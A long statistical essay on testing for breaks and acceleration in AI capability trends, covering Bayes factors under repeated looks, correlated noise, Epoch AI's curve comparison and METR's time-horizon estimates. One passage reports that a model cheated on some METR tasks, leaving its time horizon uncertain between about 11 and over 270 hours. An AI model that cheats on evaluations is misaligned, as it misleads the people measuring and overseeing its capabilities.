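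But this average is over breaks drawn from the analyst's own prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) tested priors chosen only as convenient defaults. They simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The reported odds were right when they drew the true effects from the prior, but when they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds reported at early stops were on average significantly too high. The error was much milder with a fixed sample size. A prior for the size of a break in AI progress is partly a guess, and frequent testing makes the posterior more sensitive to that guess.

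The third meaning is a limit on false alarms. If there is no break, the expected value of the next Bayes factor equals its current value, and the Bayes factor starts at 1. Ville's inequality then says that

$$P(\text{the Bayes factor ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

An analyst who waits for a Bayes factor of 20 will therefore raise a false alarm in at most 5% of steady series, however many times they test. This holds for any proper prior that the analyst fixes in advance, even a badly wrong one. The extended example has a Bayes factor of 8.8, well short of 20.

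Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, checked this on simulated comparisons of two product versions, with up to 5,000 observations for each. Waiting for a Bayes factor of 20 gave false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. Stopping as soon as the posterior probability that one version was better passed 95%, with a flat prior, gave false alarms in 30% of cases, the same rate as repeated classical tests. A flat prior on the difference gives no weight to "no change", so the posterior only describes the direction of the change. A statement such as "there is a 95% probability that progress sped up" has the same weakness if it comes from a model that rules out a steady pace.

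The Bayes factors in the table of quarters 11 to 14 do not quite meet Ville's conditions, for three reasons.

- **The prior for the date changes.** The calculation spreads the prior over seven dates after quarter 12 and nine after quarter 14. De Heide and Grünwald warn about priors that depend on the sample size. A constant chance of a break in each quarter avoids this.
- **The null hypothesis has unknown parameters.** Ville's inequality applies directly when "no break" specifies the distribution completely. In practice the old average and the noise are unknown, and inserting estimates as if they were exact loses the guarantee. de Heide and Grünwald explain that certain priors preserve it. A flat prior for the overall average and one spread evenly over the logarithm of the noise qualify, if the noise is normal and independent, so the exact formula for the Bayes factor is safe once the date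 prior is fixed. According to Hendriksen and colleagues, the stopping rule must also not depend on the units or zero point of the data, which is true of "stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20".
- **BIC uses the best-fitting averages.** For a steady series, the expected value of the BIC approximation is infinite instead of 1, because rare datasets give enormous ratios. Ville's inequality therefore gives no limit at all. The practical damage is probably modest, since a single look at twelve steady quarters, with the date known, gives a value above 20 less than 1% of the time.

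Repeated testing can therefore still cause false alarms in Bayesian monitoring, but an analyst can protect against them with a proper prior, a fixed prior on the break date and an exact calculation. It is harder to make the posterior itself trustworthy, because the prior must be roughly right.

### A rule for four or five new scores a year

With so few scores, it is best to plan a limited number of looks, such as twenty over the next four or five years. A guarantee that holds indefinitely reduces statistical power because it also covers decades when nobody intends to monitor the same index. Schultzberg and Frånberg found a similar trade-off with a maximum sample size of 1,000 in each group. A classical design with 14 planned looks detected 99.6% of real effects, compared with 94.1% for a Bayes factor test that could continue indefinitely.

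An analyst can raise the alarm with the simple e-detector or with Page's CUSUM and a cautious baseline. Both are easy to update and respond quickly to a change in the chosen direction. The e-detector has a ready-made alarm level of 400 for twenty looks, but this is conservative, and simulation will usually allow a lower one. The analyst simulates many series with no break and with the same history, release dates and noise as the real one, re-estimates the old trend in each, and runs all twenty looks. The alarm level is then set at the value that 5% of these series reach at any look. Because each simulated series includes the error in estimating the baseline, this also addresses the main weakness of CUSUM.

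An analyst who expects a bend in the index should compare each new score with the old line and allow the expected gap to grow with time. The simple recursions no longer apply, but with only twenty scores, a computer can recalculate the evidence for every possible starting date and add it up.

Ho and colleagues suggested drawing on sequential testing to reduce false alarms from their acceleration detector. In a simple test with a known break date, tightening the significance level from 5% to McPherson's 1.07% requires about 47% more evidence for the same power at a given look. Because the evidence for a slope change grows with the cube of time, the analyst waits only about 14% longer.

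## When the noise drifts or is correlated

Most of the calculations so far treat the error in each score as independent of the one before it. If above-trend models tend to come in clusters, a series with no break will still spend long stretches on one side of the trend line. These stretches look like breaks, so both the sup-F test and the Bayes factor overstate the evidence for a break.

### Correlated noise

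The simplest model of such noise is a first-order autoregression, in which each error *u* is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a fresh shock ε:

$$u_t=\rho\,u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors, also called the autocorrelation. If it is 0.5, errors two steps apart have a correlation of 0.25, errors three steps apart 0.125, and so on. In a long series, these correlations multiply the variance of an average by 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + …), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 3 in this case. So *n* correlated points carry only as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

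$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, *n* observations are equivalent to only about *n*/3 independent ones, and an F-statistic that ignores the correlation comes out about three times too large. Correcting for this would reduce the sup-F of 13.0 in the earlier fourteen-quarter example to about 4.3, which is far too small to establish a break at an unknown date.

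The Bayesian calculation is affected just as much. In a long series, an F of 13 means the data are about 665 times more probable with the best break than with none, while an F of 4.3 means they are about 9 times more probable. The logarithm of this ratio is overstated threefold, and correcting it doesn't reduce the penalties for the break date and the extra average. A Bayes factor that seemed to favour a break can therefore fall below 1.

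Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the effect of ignoring autocorrelation in a related field, turn-by-turn evaluation of chatbot conversations. Of 81 associations that passed a standard significance test, 34 were no longer significant after Schessl corrected for the dependence between turns. In one worked example, 200 turns with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 22 independent turns, and correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.51. Of about 30 recent papers Schessl surveyed, 26 made no such correction.

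Mild correlation does less harm. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) reports simulations with correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The method's confidence intervals were reasonably accurate when correlation was low, but stronger correlation made them less reliable and could create spurious peaks in the search for breaks.

### Why neighbouring releases err together

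Of the 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's study of its index, 10 came from OpenAI and 5 from Google or Google DeepMind. Some neighbouring models in the series are closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro, or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If a set of benchmarks suits one of them, it will probably suit the other too. Companies also adopt each other's methods, so a training technique that raises benchmark scores more than general ability can inflate several companies' scores at once.

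Keeping only record scores also adds correlation. If a model scores three points too high, the next model enters the series only if it is good or lucky enough to beat that score, so lucky scores tend to follow lucky scores. Repeating the current record for each day until it is broken makes the correlation much stronger. Schessl found the same pattern in conversation metrics, where running totals had an average correlation of 0.93 between turns, while a measure of the change from one turn to the next had only 0.06.

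The correlation may also change over time. Epoch AI's series has gaps of almost a year on either side of GPT-4, but six models set records between April and November 2025. Models released closer together probably share more of their methods and errors. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that the dependence between neighbouring values can change while the distribution of each value stays the same. A plot of the scores might show nothing unusual, but an adjustment that assumes a constant correlation would be wrong for part of the series.

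### Noise that drifts

When ρ reaches 1, shocks no longer fade, and the noise becomes a random walk. Each error is the previous error plus a new shock, so the series can wander far from its trend with no tendency to return. AI capability could plausibly behave like this, because when a company finds a better training method, later models usually keep the benefit.

A random walk is easily mistaken for a trend with a break. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed in *Spurious Break* that an analyst who looks for a break in a random walk can be led to estimate one near the middle even though none exists. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) showed in *Spurious number of breaks* that BIC also finds too many breaks in a random walk that has none.

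The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If we fit a straight line to a long random walk and then allow a bend at the midpoint, the bend removes on average three-eighths of the squared residuals. With 17 evenly spaced points, this corresponds to an F of roughly 8:

$$F\approx\frac{0.375}{0.625/(17-3)}\approx 8$$

Without a break, F would be around 1 if the noise were independent, but under a random walk it is typically about 58 with 100 points. A longer series makes this false evidence of a break stronger, as does searching for the best break date. The April 2024 bend in the ECI has an F of about 10 and lies 59% of the way through the series, so drifting noise around a steady trend could easily have produced it.

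Conversely, Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests tend to misclassify a stable trend with a break as a random walk if analysts ignore the break. Aylar (2014), in *Essays on Time Series Econometrics*, calls the problem circular, because analysts need to know the type of noise to test for a break, and need to know whether there was a break to identify the noise.

### How drift slows the evidence

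Drift also changes how quickly evidence for a real slope change accumulates. Suppose the slope rises by *D* points a year, and the variance of the drift grows by *v* each year. After *T* years, the series should be *DT* points above its old path, but the drift alone has a variance of *vT*. If the analyst knows the old slope, the expected evidence is

$$E=\frac{(DT)^2}{2vT}=\frac{D^2\,T}{2v}$$

When the noise follows a random walk, information about the trend's slope grows in proportion to time, rather than with the cube of time as it does when the noise is independent. More releases over the same period add no information, because they only sample the same random walk more often.

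The earlier formula gave 4.4 units of evidence in the first year for the ECI's increase of 7.1 points a year. The table compares that case with one where the noise drifts by about 2.4 points in a typical year, chosen so that both cases start with 4.4 units. The target is again 7.5 units.

| | Independent noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence after 1 year | 4.4 units | 4.4 units |
| Evidence after 2 years | 35 units | 8.8 units |
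| Time to reach 7.5 units | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| The same, for a slope change half as large | 1.9 years | 6.8 years |
| The same, for the full change with 2.3 years of earlier data | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |

Drift matters most for small breaks and short histories. Aylar's results for long series follow the same pattern. Making a series four times as long reduces the smallest slope change a test can detect to one-eighth of its previous size when the noise is stable, but only to half when the noise is a random walk.

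### Correcting the sup-F test

The usual correction replaces the noise variance in the F-statistic with the long-run variance, which includes the correlations at all distances:

$$\omega^2=\sigma^2\,\big(1+2\rho_1+2\rho_2+2\rho_3+\dots\big)$$

This works well in long series with moderate correlation. Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that the standard theory of breaks allows many kinds of correlated noise but excludes random walks.

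In a short series, an analyst can estimate only the first few correlations and usually gives the more distant ones less weight. A common rule, which Aylar uses in simulations, includes just two correlations for 17 points, with weights of two-thirds and one-third. If ρ were 0.5 and the analyst knew it exactly, this rule would multiply the variance by 1.8 instead of 3.

Estimates of serial correlation also tend to be too low. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) covers medical trials on a single patient, which are about as short as a frontier series. It describes a correction that adds (1 − ρ²)/(*n* − 1) to the estimate, or about 0.06 for 17 points and an estimate of 0.3.

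The analyst can also overcorrect. If they estimate the noise without allowing for a break, a real break inflates the estimate and becomes harder to detect. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which one version of the sup test became less likely to detect a shift as the shift grew, until its power fell to zero.

### Tests that allow for either kind of noise

Perron and Yabu (2009), in *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*, designed a test for analysts who do not know whether the noise is stable or a random walk ("integrated" is the econometricians' word for the latter). In outline, it works as follows:

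1. Fit a trend with a break at a candidate date, and estimate from the residuals how strongly each error carries over to the next. Correct this estimate for its downward bias.
2. If the estimate is close to 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Subtract that fraction of the previous value from every value of the series and of the trend terms, then refit and test for the break.
4. Repeat for every candidate date, and combine the results with Andrews and Ploberger's exponential average.

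This tests the scores when the fraction is 0 and the gains from one score to the next when it is 1. The second step lets the test switch between the two. In long series, its false-alarm rate is about the same for both kinds of noise, and its power is often close to that of a test that uses the true fraction. Kejriwal and Perron extend the test to several breaks in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*.

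*Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* instead takes a weighted average of a test on the scores and a test on the gains, with weights that depend on the apparent type of noise. Aylar runs both tests and reports a break if either exceeds its limit. This doesn't double the false alarms, because under stable noise the test on the gains almost never reports a break. Under a random walk, the result of the test on the scores stays small because it is divided by a variance estimate that grows very large.

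Aylar simulated random walks without a break to see how often these two tests raised false alarms at a nominal rate of 5%.

| Points in the series | Type of break tested | Weighted average | Aylar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Slope only | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | Slope and level | 28% | 8% |
| 300 | Slope only | 10% | 7% |
| 300 | Slope and level | 15% | 6% |

The comparison may favour Aylar's test because Aylar ran the simulations, but both tests exceed 5% even with 100 points. The guarantees are for long series, so they can't be relied on with 17 points.

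### Resampling correlated data

Simulated p-values also need care. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* warns that shuffling individual values destroys any correlation in a steady series. The warning applies to the shuffling check on the twelve quarters and to any bootstrap that treats the residuals one at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn obtained their p-value for the break in research taste in that way. Their sup-F of 26.5 is large, but correcting for a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 8.8, not far above the 7.2 (p = 0.12) they found for the performance multiplier. Their second bootstrap allows for errors shared through the tasks, but not for true capability wandering around its trend.

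One remedy is a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive residuals so that neighbours stay together. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) recommends this for trends in air pollution, where monitoring stations supply long records. Seventeen releases contain only five separate blocks of three, so the artificial series would mostly repeat the same few stretches. Resampling whole companies, as Schessl resampled whole conversations, has a similar problem because two companies supplied 15 of the 17 releases.

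A fitted-model bootstrap is more practical with so few data points. It works like the earlier bootstraps, except that the artificial series are steady trends with autoregressive noise. Seventeen points are too few to estimate the correlation ρ well, so it is better to repeat the bootstrap with ρ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and report where the p-value passes 0.05. Readers can then judge whether a correlation that high is plausible.

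Correlated noise also affects repeated monitoring. A correlation of 0.5 triples the variance of a long running sum of errors, so a CUSUM set up for independent noise will raise more false alarms. Positive correlation also breaks the e-detector's condition on the expected gain, because a high gain then predicts another. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) develops a monitoring test for autoregressive data.

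### Letting a Bayesian model choose the noise

A Bayesian analysis can treat the type of noise as unknown and compare steady and broken trends, each with independent and with correlated noise. A fuller analysis would add random-walk noise, with a prior on the size of its steps. This prior matters as much as the one on the size of the break, because if it allows very large steps, the drift can look like almost any break.

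We can use BIC to approximate the comparison for the ECI. The table shows how much more probable the data are under each model than under a straight line with independent noise, before and after BIC's penalties for extra parameters. We set the correlation at 0.5 but count it as one fitted parameter.

| Model | Improvement in fit | After BIC's penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend, independent noise | 1 | 1 |
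| Steady trend, correlated noise | 10 | 2.4 |
| Bend in April 2024, independent noise | 98 | 5.7 |
| Bend in April 2024, correlated noise | 133 | 1.9 |

If all four models are equally likely beforehand, the two with a bend have a combined probability of 69%, down from 85% when independent noise was the only option. BIC already overstated the evidence for the break in this series, so a more exact calculation would probably give less than 69%. Correlated noise alone accounts for half of the bend's improvement in fit on a logarithmic scale.

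*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) suggests checking how far apart the competing models' BIC scores are. The scores are often similar when correlated noise has produced false breaks, and tend to differ more when a break is genuine. Epoch AI's scores are fairly close, at 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one.

Some Bayesian methods can tolerate weak dependence without modelling it. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) describes one that remained somewhat robust in a simulation with weak dependence, after a small adjustment to its detection rule. This is weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier series, where the dependence may be strong.

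### Noise that changes in size

The published intervals for the ECI's first three records, from December 2021 and January 2022, are 27 to 33 points wide, compared with roughly 4 to 7 points for the records of 2025. The early models also have larger residuals. The first five typically fall 4.6 points from Epoch AI's bent line, compared with 1.6 for the other twelve, and account for 78% of the residual sum of squares.

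An ordinary F-statistic uses one average noise level for the whole series. This understates the uncertainty of the early slope and overstates that of the late one, so the overall effect on the test could go either way. Weighting each score by its published error, with an allowance of 2 points for true scatter, does not settle the matter:

- If the published errors are right in absolute size, F falls from 10 to 6.3, slightly below the 6.7 that a search for a bend requires when the noise level is known.
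- If they are right only relative to each other, and the residuals set the overall noise level, F rises to about 16.

The two results differ because the scores lie closer to the bent line than the published errors would predict, possibly because neighbouring models share much of their error. A shared error moves several scores together, so it adds little visible scatter but can still bend the trend. If that is the explanation, the lower figure is safer.

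*Testing for breaks in variance structures with smooth changes* (2017) shows that the usual tests for a sudden change in variance report false breaks when the variance changes smoothly. On the ECI, a gradual fall in noise is at least as plausible as a sudden one, since newer models have generally been tested on more of the benchmarks. Using these tests to find a date when the noise changed, and then treating the periods before and after it separately, may therefore be misleading.

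### What seventeen points can show

The residuals of the ECI's 17 records illustrate the circular problem. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.47 around a straight line but only 0.23 around the bent line, because the bend removes the long runs on one side. A pure random walk of this length would typically show a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 after a line is fitted, so 0.47 is what we would expect from drift without a break. However, a real break with nearly independent noise could also produce it.

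Even if we knew the bend was real, the estimated correlation of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.24, so the true correlation could be zero or well above 0.5. Knowing the break date would not fully solve the problem. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) found that standard tests for correlation fail in series with many shifts even when the analyst knows every date and subtracts each segment's average.

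Seventeen points are enough to show the large difference between early and late noise. They are also evidence against independent noise around a straight line, which would rarely give a correlation as high as 0.47. But they cannot separate a break from drift. Better evidence about the noise has to come from outside the frontier series. Repeated runs of the same model measure luck in testing, and the other 132 models in Epoch AI's data could show whether models from the same company or the same months tend to fall on the same side of the trend.

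An analyst should therefore report the result under at least two noise models, one with independent errors and one with strong correlation or drift. The next table does this for a bend in the ECI on 8 April 2024. The Bayes factors assume that slope changes are typically about 7 points a year and that the analyst knew the date in advance.

| Noise model | Estimated rise in slope, points a year | F | Bayes factor |
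|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal size | 7.1 | 10.0 | 11 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Random walk, one step per release | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The estimated change in slope hardly varies, but the evidence that it is more than noise almost disappears. Averaging over unknown dates reduces the first Bayes factor from 11 to about 3, as calculated earlier, and would probably bring the second close to 1. (The F of 5.0 is higher than the 3.3 that dividing by three would give, because that rule is meant for long series.)

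The random walk is probably too pessimistic for the whole series, since some of the scatter is measurement error, which does not accumulate. Assuming independent noise is too optimistic, because many of the AI models are related. If the correlation is around 0.5, the ECI data up to December 2025 favour a break only slightly, and a forecaster's conclusion would depend mostly on the prior and on evidence from other measures.

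## Telling a break from a curve or a one-off jump

A test for a break compares a straight line with a bent one, so it can indicate a break whenever the straight line is wrong. The trend may have changed pace at some date, or it may instead have steepened gradually, jumped once and returned to its old pace, or followed overlapping S-curves, in which each new technique brings rapid gains that later level off. These explanations lead to very different forecasts. To choose between them, an analyst has to compare them with each other as well as with a straight line.

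### How much evidence separates the rivals

Suppose capability follows a parabola, so its growth rate rises steadily. Fitting a line with one bend at the midpoint removes 15/16 of the squared distance between the curve and a straight line. A test for a break will therefore flag the parabola almost as easily as a real bend, and only 1/16 of the evidence against a straight line is also evidence against a bend.

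A one-off jump is easier to distinguish from a bend than a smooth curve is. If the trend really bends at the midpoint, the best-fitting line with one jump and no change of slope has its jump about three-quarters of the way through the series. Adding that jump removes 57% of the squared distance between the bent trend and the best straight line, and the remaining 43% is evidence against the jump. The table shows how much evidence against a straight line an analyst would need to have the usual 7.5 units against the rival.

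| What really happened | Rival explanation | Share of the evidence that counts against the rival | Units needed against a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration (parabola) | Bend at the midpoint | 6% | 120 |
| Bend at the midpoint | One-off jump | 43% | 18 |

These figures assume many evenly spaced releases with independent noise. Adding a 2024 bend to a straight line improved the fit to the ECI by only about 4.6 units. With an improvement that small, we would expect the fits of a bend and a jump to differ by about 2 units, and those of a bend and a smooth curve by a negligible 0.3.

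An S-curve added to a steady trend is harder still to rule out. It looks like a slope change while it is rising and like a one-off jump after it levels off, so analysts can identify it only once it has started to level off.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves by how well they forecast scores they had not been fitted to. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because fitting the noise does not improve a flexible curve's forecasts. In the curves' formulas, *t* is the time since the first observation.

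| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | May jump and change |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line or a line with one breakpoint, chosen by BIC | May change at one date |
| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
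| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises, more sharply if *p* is large |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and the WeirdML index. It built the last two itself, using S-shaped curves like those used to build the ECI. The mathematics index draws on individual questions from several benchmarks, including competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is unattainable.

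The forecasts used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, forecast all later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It measured the typical error for the next release and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month horizon as the main one beforehand.

The reasoning split, which includes a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, gave the best forecasts across the first three measures, but the straight line forecast best on WeirdML.

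Several other curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI repeatedly dropped part of the data and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. On each of the three accelerating measures, several of the steepening curves forecast well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not pin down the growth rate.

The study is good evidence against one steady line, but weaker evidence for the split. Fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, so many of the forecast errors come from overlapping periods. The split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date, and analysts knew by 2026 that this distinction had turned out to matter. The label is also imprecise. Within a few months, companies began to use more computing while models answered,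 did more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and released models that write out their reasoning, so the split cannot separate these causes.

The study's eight curves do not include a pure jump with an unchanged slope, though the much faster trend among reasoning models counts against that explanation. They also do not include a curve that levels off, so the study could not have found a plateau.

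### How the time-horizon trend changed

When Kwa and colleagues at METR reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025, they added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible new doubling time at four months.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The apparent acceleration became stronger.

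| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of this change came from revised measurements rather than new models. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. This widened the gap between them from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, making the pace between their release dates 27% faster. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 2019 trend combines old estimates for those models with new ones for the rest. Lowering the estimate for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 helps create a bend in the trend around GPT-4.

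METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new testing software. METR considers the new task set better, partly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so anyone who tests this series should say which version they used.

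The break date is also uncertain. One reanalysis of METR's record-setting models repeatedly dropped a random 20% of them and found the best-fitting bend, thousands of times in all. The median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024, and the middle 90% of dates ran from 2023.00 to 2024.36. Most of the uncertainty lies before the median because there were few record-setting models in 2023. Epoch AI had dated the acceleration in the same measure, time horizons, to October 2024, about half a year after that median.

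This range probably understates the uncertainty. For an average, dropping a random 20% of the data produces a spread only half the true standard error, because the trials share most of their data. An estimated break date behaves less predictably than an average, but the shared data cause a similar problem.

Smooth curves fit the time horizons too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves fitted METR's data equally well. The linear curve predicts a 125-year time horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and the quadratic curve predicts one between mid-2028 and early 2032. In a reply to an earlier version of the reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reader pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only a straight line and a slightly steepening power law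 would fit the whole period well.

### The sigmoid hypothesis

Growth may instead have already begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons, in minutes, of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025.

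A sigmoid reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best models METR measured had time horizons of about 100 minutes around that date, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the sigmoid because it was fitted to time horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithm. Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 17 minutes, several times GPT-4's time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

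METR had rejected the sigmoid because it saw no slowdown, and because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential. If an exponential trend has reached *x* and the ceiling is *L*, the corresponding sigmoid has reached

$$\frac{x}{1+x/L}$$

When an exponential trend reaches three hours, a sigmoid with the same early growth has reached 2.91 hours if its ceiling is 100 hours, and 2.99 if its ceiling is 1,000. METR's intervals typically extend a factor of two either way, which is too wide to distinguish these curves. Early data can rule out a low ceiling but provide almost no information about a high one.

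Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, in which the time horizon *h* depends on a base ability *b* and a reasoning ability *r*:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\big)$$

Both abilities follow sigmoids, and *r* is zero for non-reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The "1 +" in this formula allows the trend to accelerate. On a logarithmic scale, a sigmoid's growth rate only falls towards zero. Multiplying several plain sigmoids, as Ge and colleagues do in a theorem, adds these falling rates together, so the combined trend can only slow down. With the "1 +", reasoning contributes nothing at first and then adds growth, which bends the trend upwards before both abilities level off. A break in 2024 is therefore compatible with an approaching plateau.

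We can check the prediction against later measurements. The January revision raised the estimates around mid-2025, so the ceiling must also rise, to about five and a half hours.

| Model | Date | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours |

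The range for GPT-5.6 Sol arises because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR obtained about 11.3 hours by counting those attempts as failures, 71 by leaving them out, and over 270 by counting them as successes, and considered none of these figures robust. Even the lowest is about twice the ceiling of five or six hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It would have had little need for this warning if time horizons had levelled off at five or six.

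The simple sigmoid has therefore failed. The two-part model is harder to judge, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then level off. In November 2026, METR published results on a wider range of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. This is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check. The new task set includes much longer tasks, so its estimates do not simply extend the old series.

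### Breaks in scaling curves

A scaling curve shows how performance changes with training compute, or with another input such as the amount of data. Errors often fall as a power of compute, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger generalised this to curves with one or more smooth breaks. With one break, the error at compute *x* is

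$$L(x)=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here *a* is the error that remains however much compute is used. After subtracting *a*, the line falls with a slope of *c*₀ well before the break at *d*, and *c*₀ + *c*₁ well after it. The parameter *f* sets how gradual the change is. Going from 10% to 90% of the way between the two slopes takes an increase in compute by a factor of 81 to the power *f*. That factor is about 1.5 when *f* is 0.1, which looks like a corner, and 81 when *f* is 1, which looks like a smooth curve.

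An analyst can apply the same idea to a trend over time by replacing the sharp bend max(0, *t* − τ) with *f* ln(1 + e^((*t* − τ)/*f*)). This puts sharp breaks and gradual accelerations in one family of curves, and fitting *f* to the data estimates how sharp the change was. Seventeen noisy scores are too few to estimate *f* well, because they provide little evidence for distinguishing a bend from a curve.

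Caballero and colleagues fitted patterns that a simple power law cannot fit, such as models suddenly improving at arithmetic. They also recognised that nobody can predict a very sharp break from data well before it.

Later work showed that some sudden improvements come from the metric. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance that each token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong, and an answer counts as correct only if all 30 of its tokens are right.

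| Compute | Error per token | Correct answers | Logit of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | −6.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | −3.1 |
| 100 | 5% | 21% | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 47% | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 69% | 0.8 |

All three columns describe the same models. The logarithm of the error per token falls in a straight line. The share of correct answers hardly changes at first and then rises sharply, so a test would find an acceleration. On the logit scale, each gain is smaller than the one before, so a test would find a slowdown.

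In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the sudden improvements reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option most likely. Smoother metrics often turned the jump into a gradual rise. But the metric does not explain every case. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance level, even under smooth metrics, until their training loss (the error in predicting text) fell below a threshold.

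Time horizons have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which is nearly four doublings, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. The best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Even if ability had risen steadily, true time horizons would have grown faster in those years and more slowly afterwards.

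METR's published estimates are mostly free of this distortion. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found its estimates almost identical, after rescaling, to direct estimates of the models' ability. An analyst could test the direct estimates for a break. The distortion may return as METR adds longer tasks, because difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly with human time in the new range.

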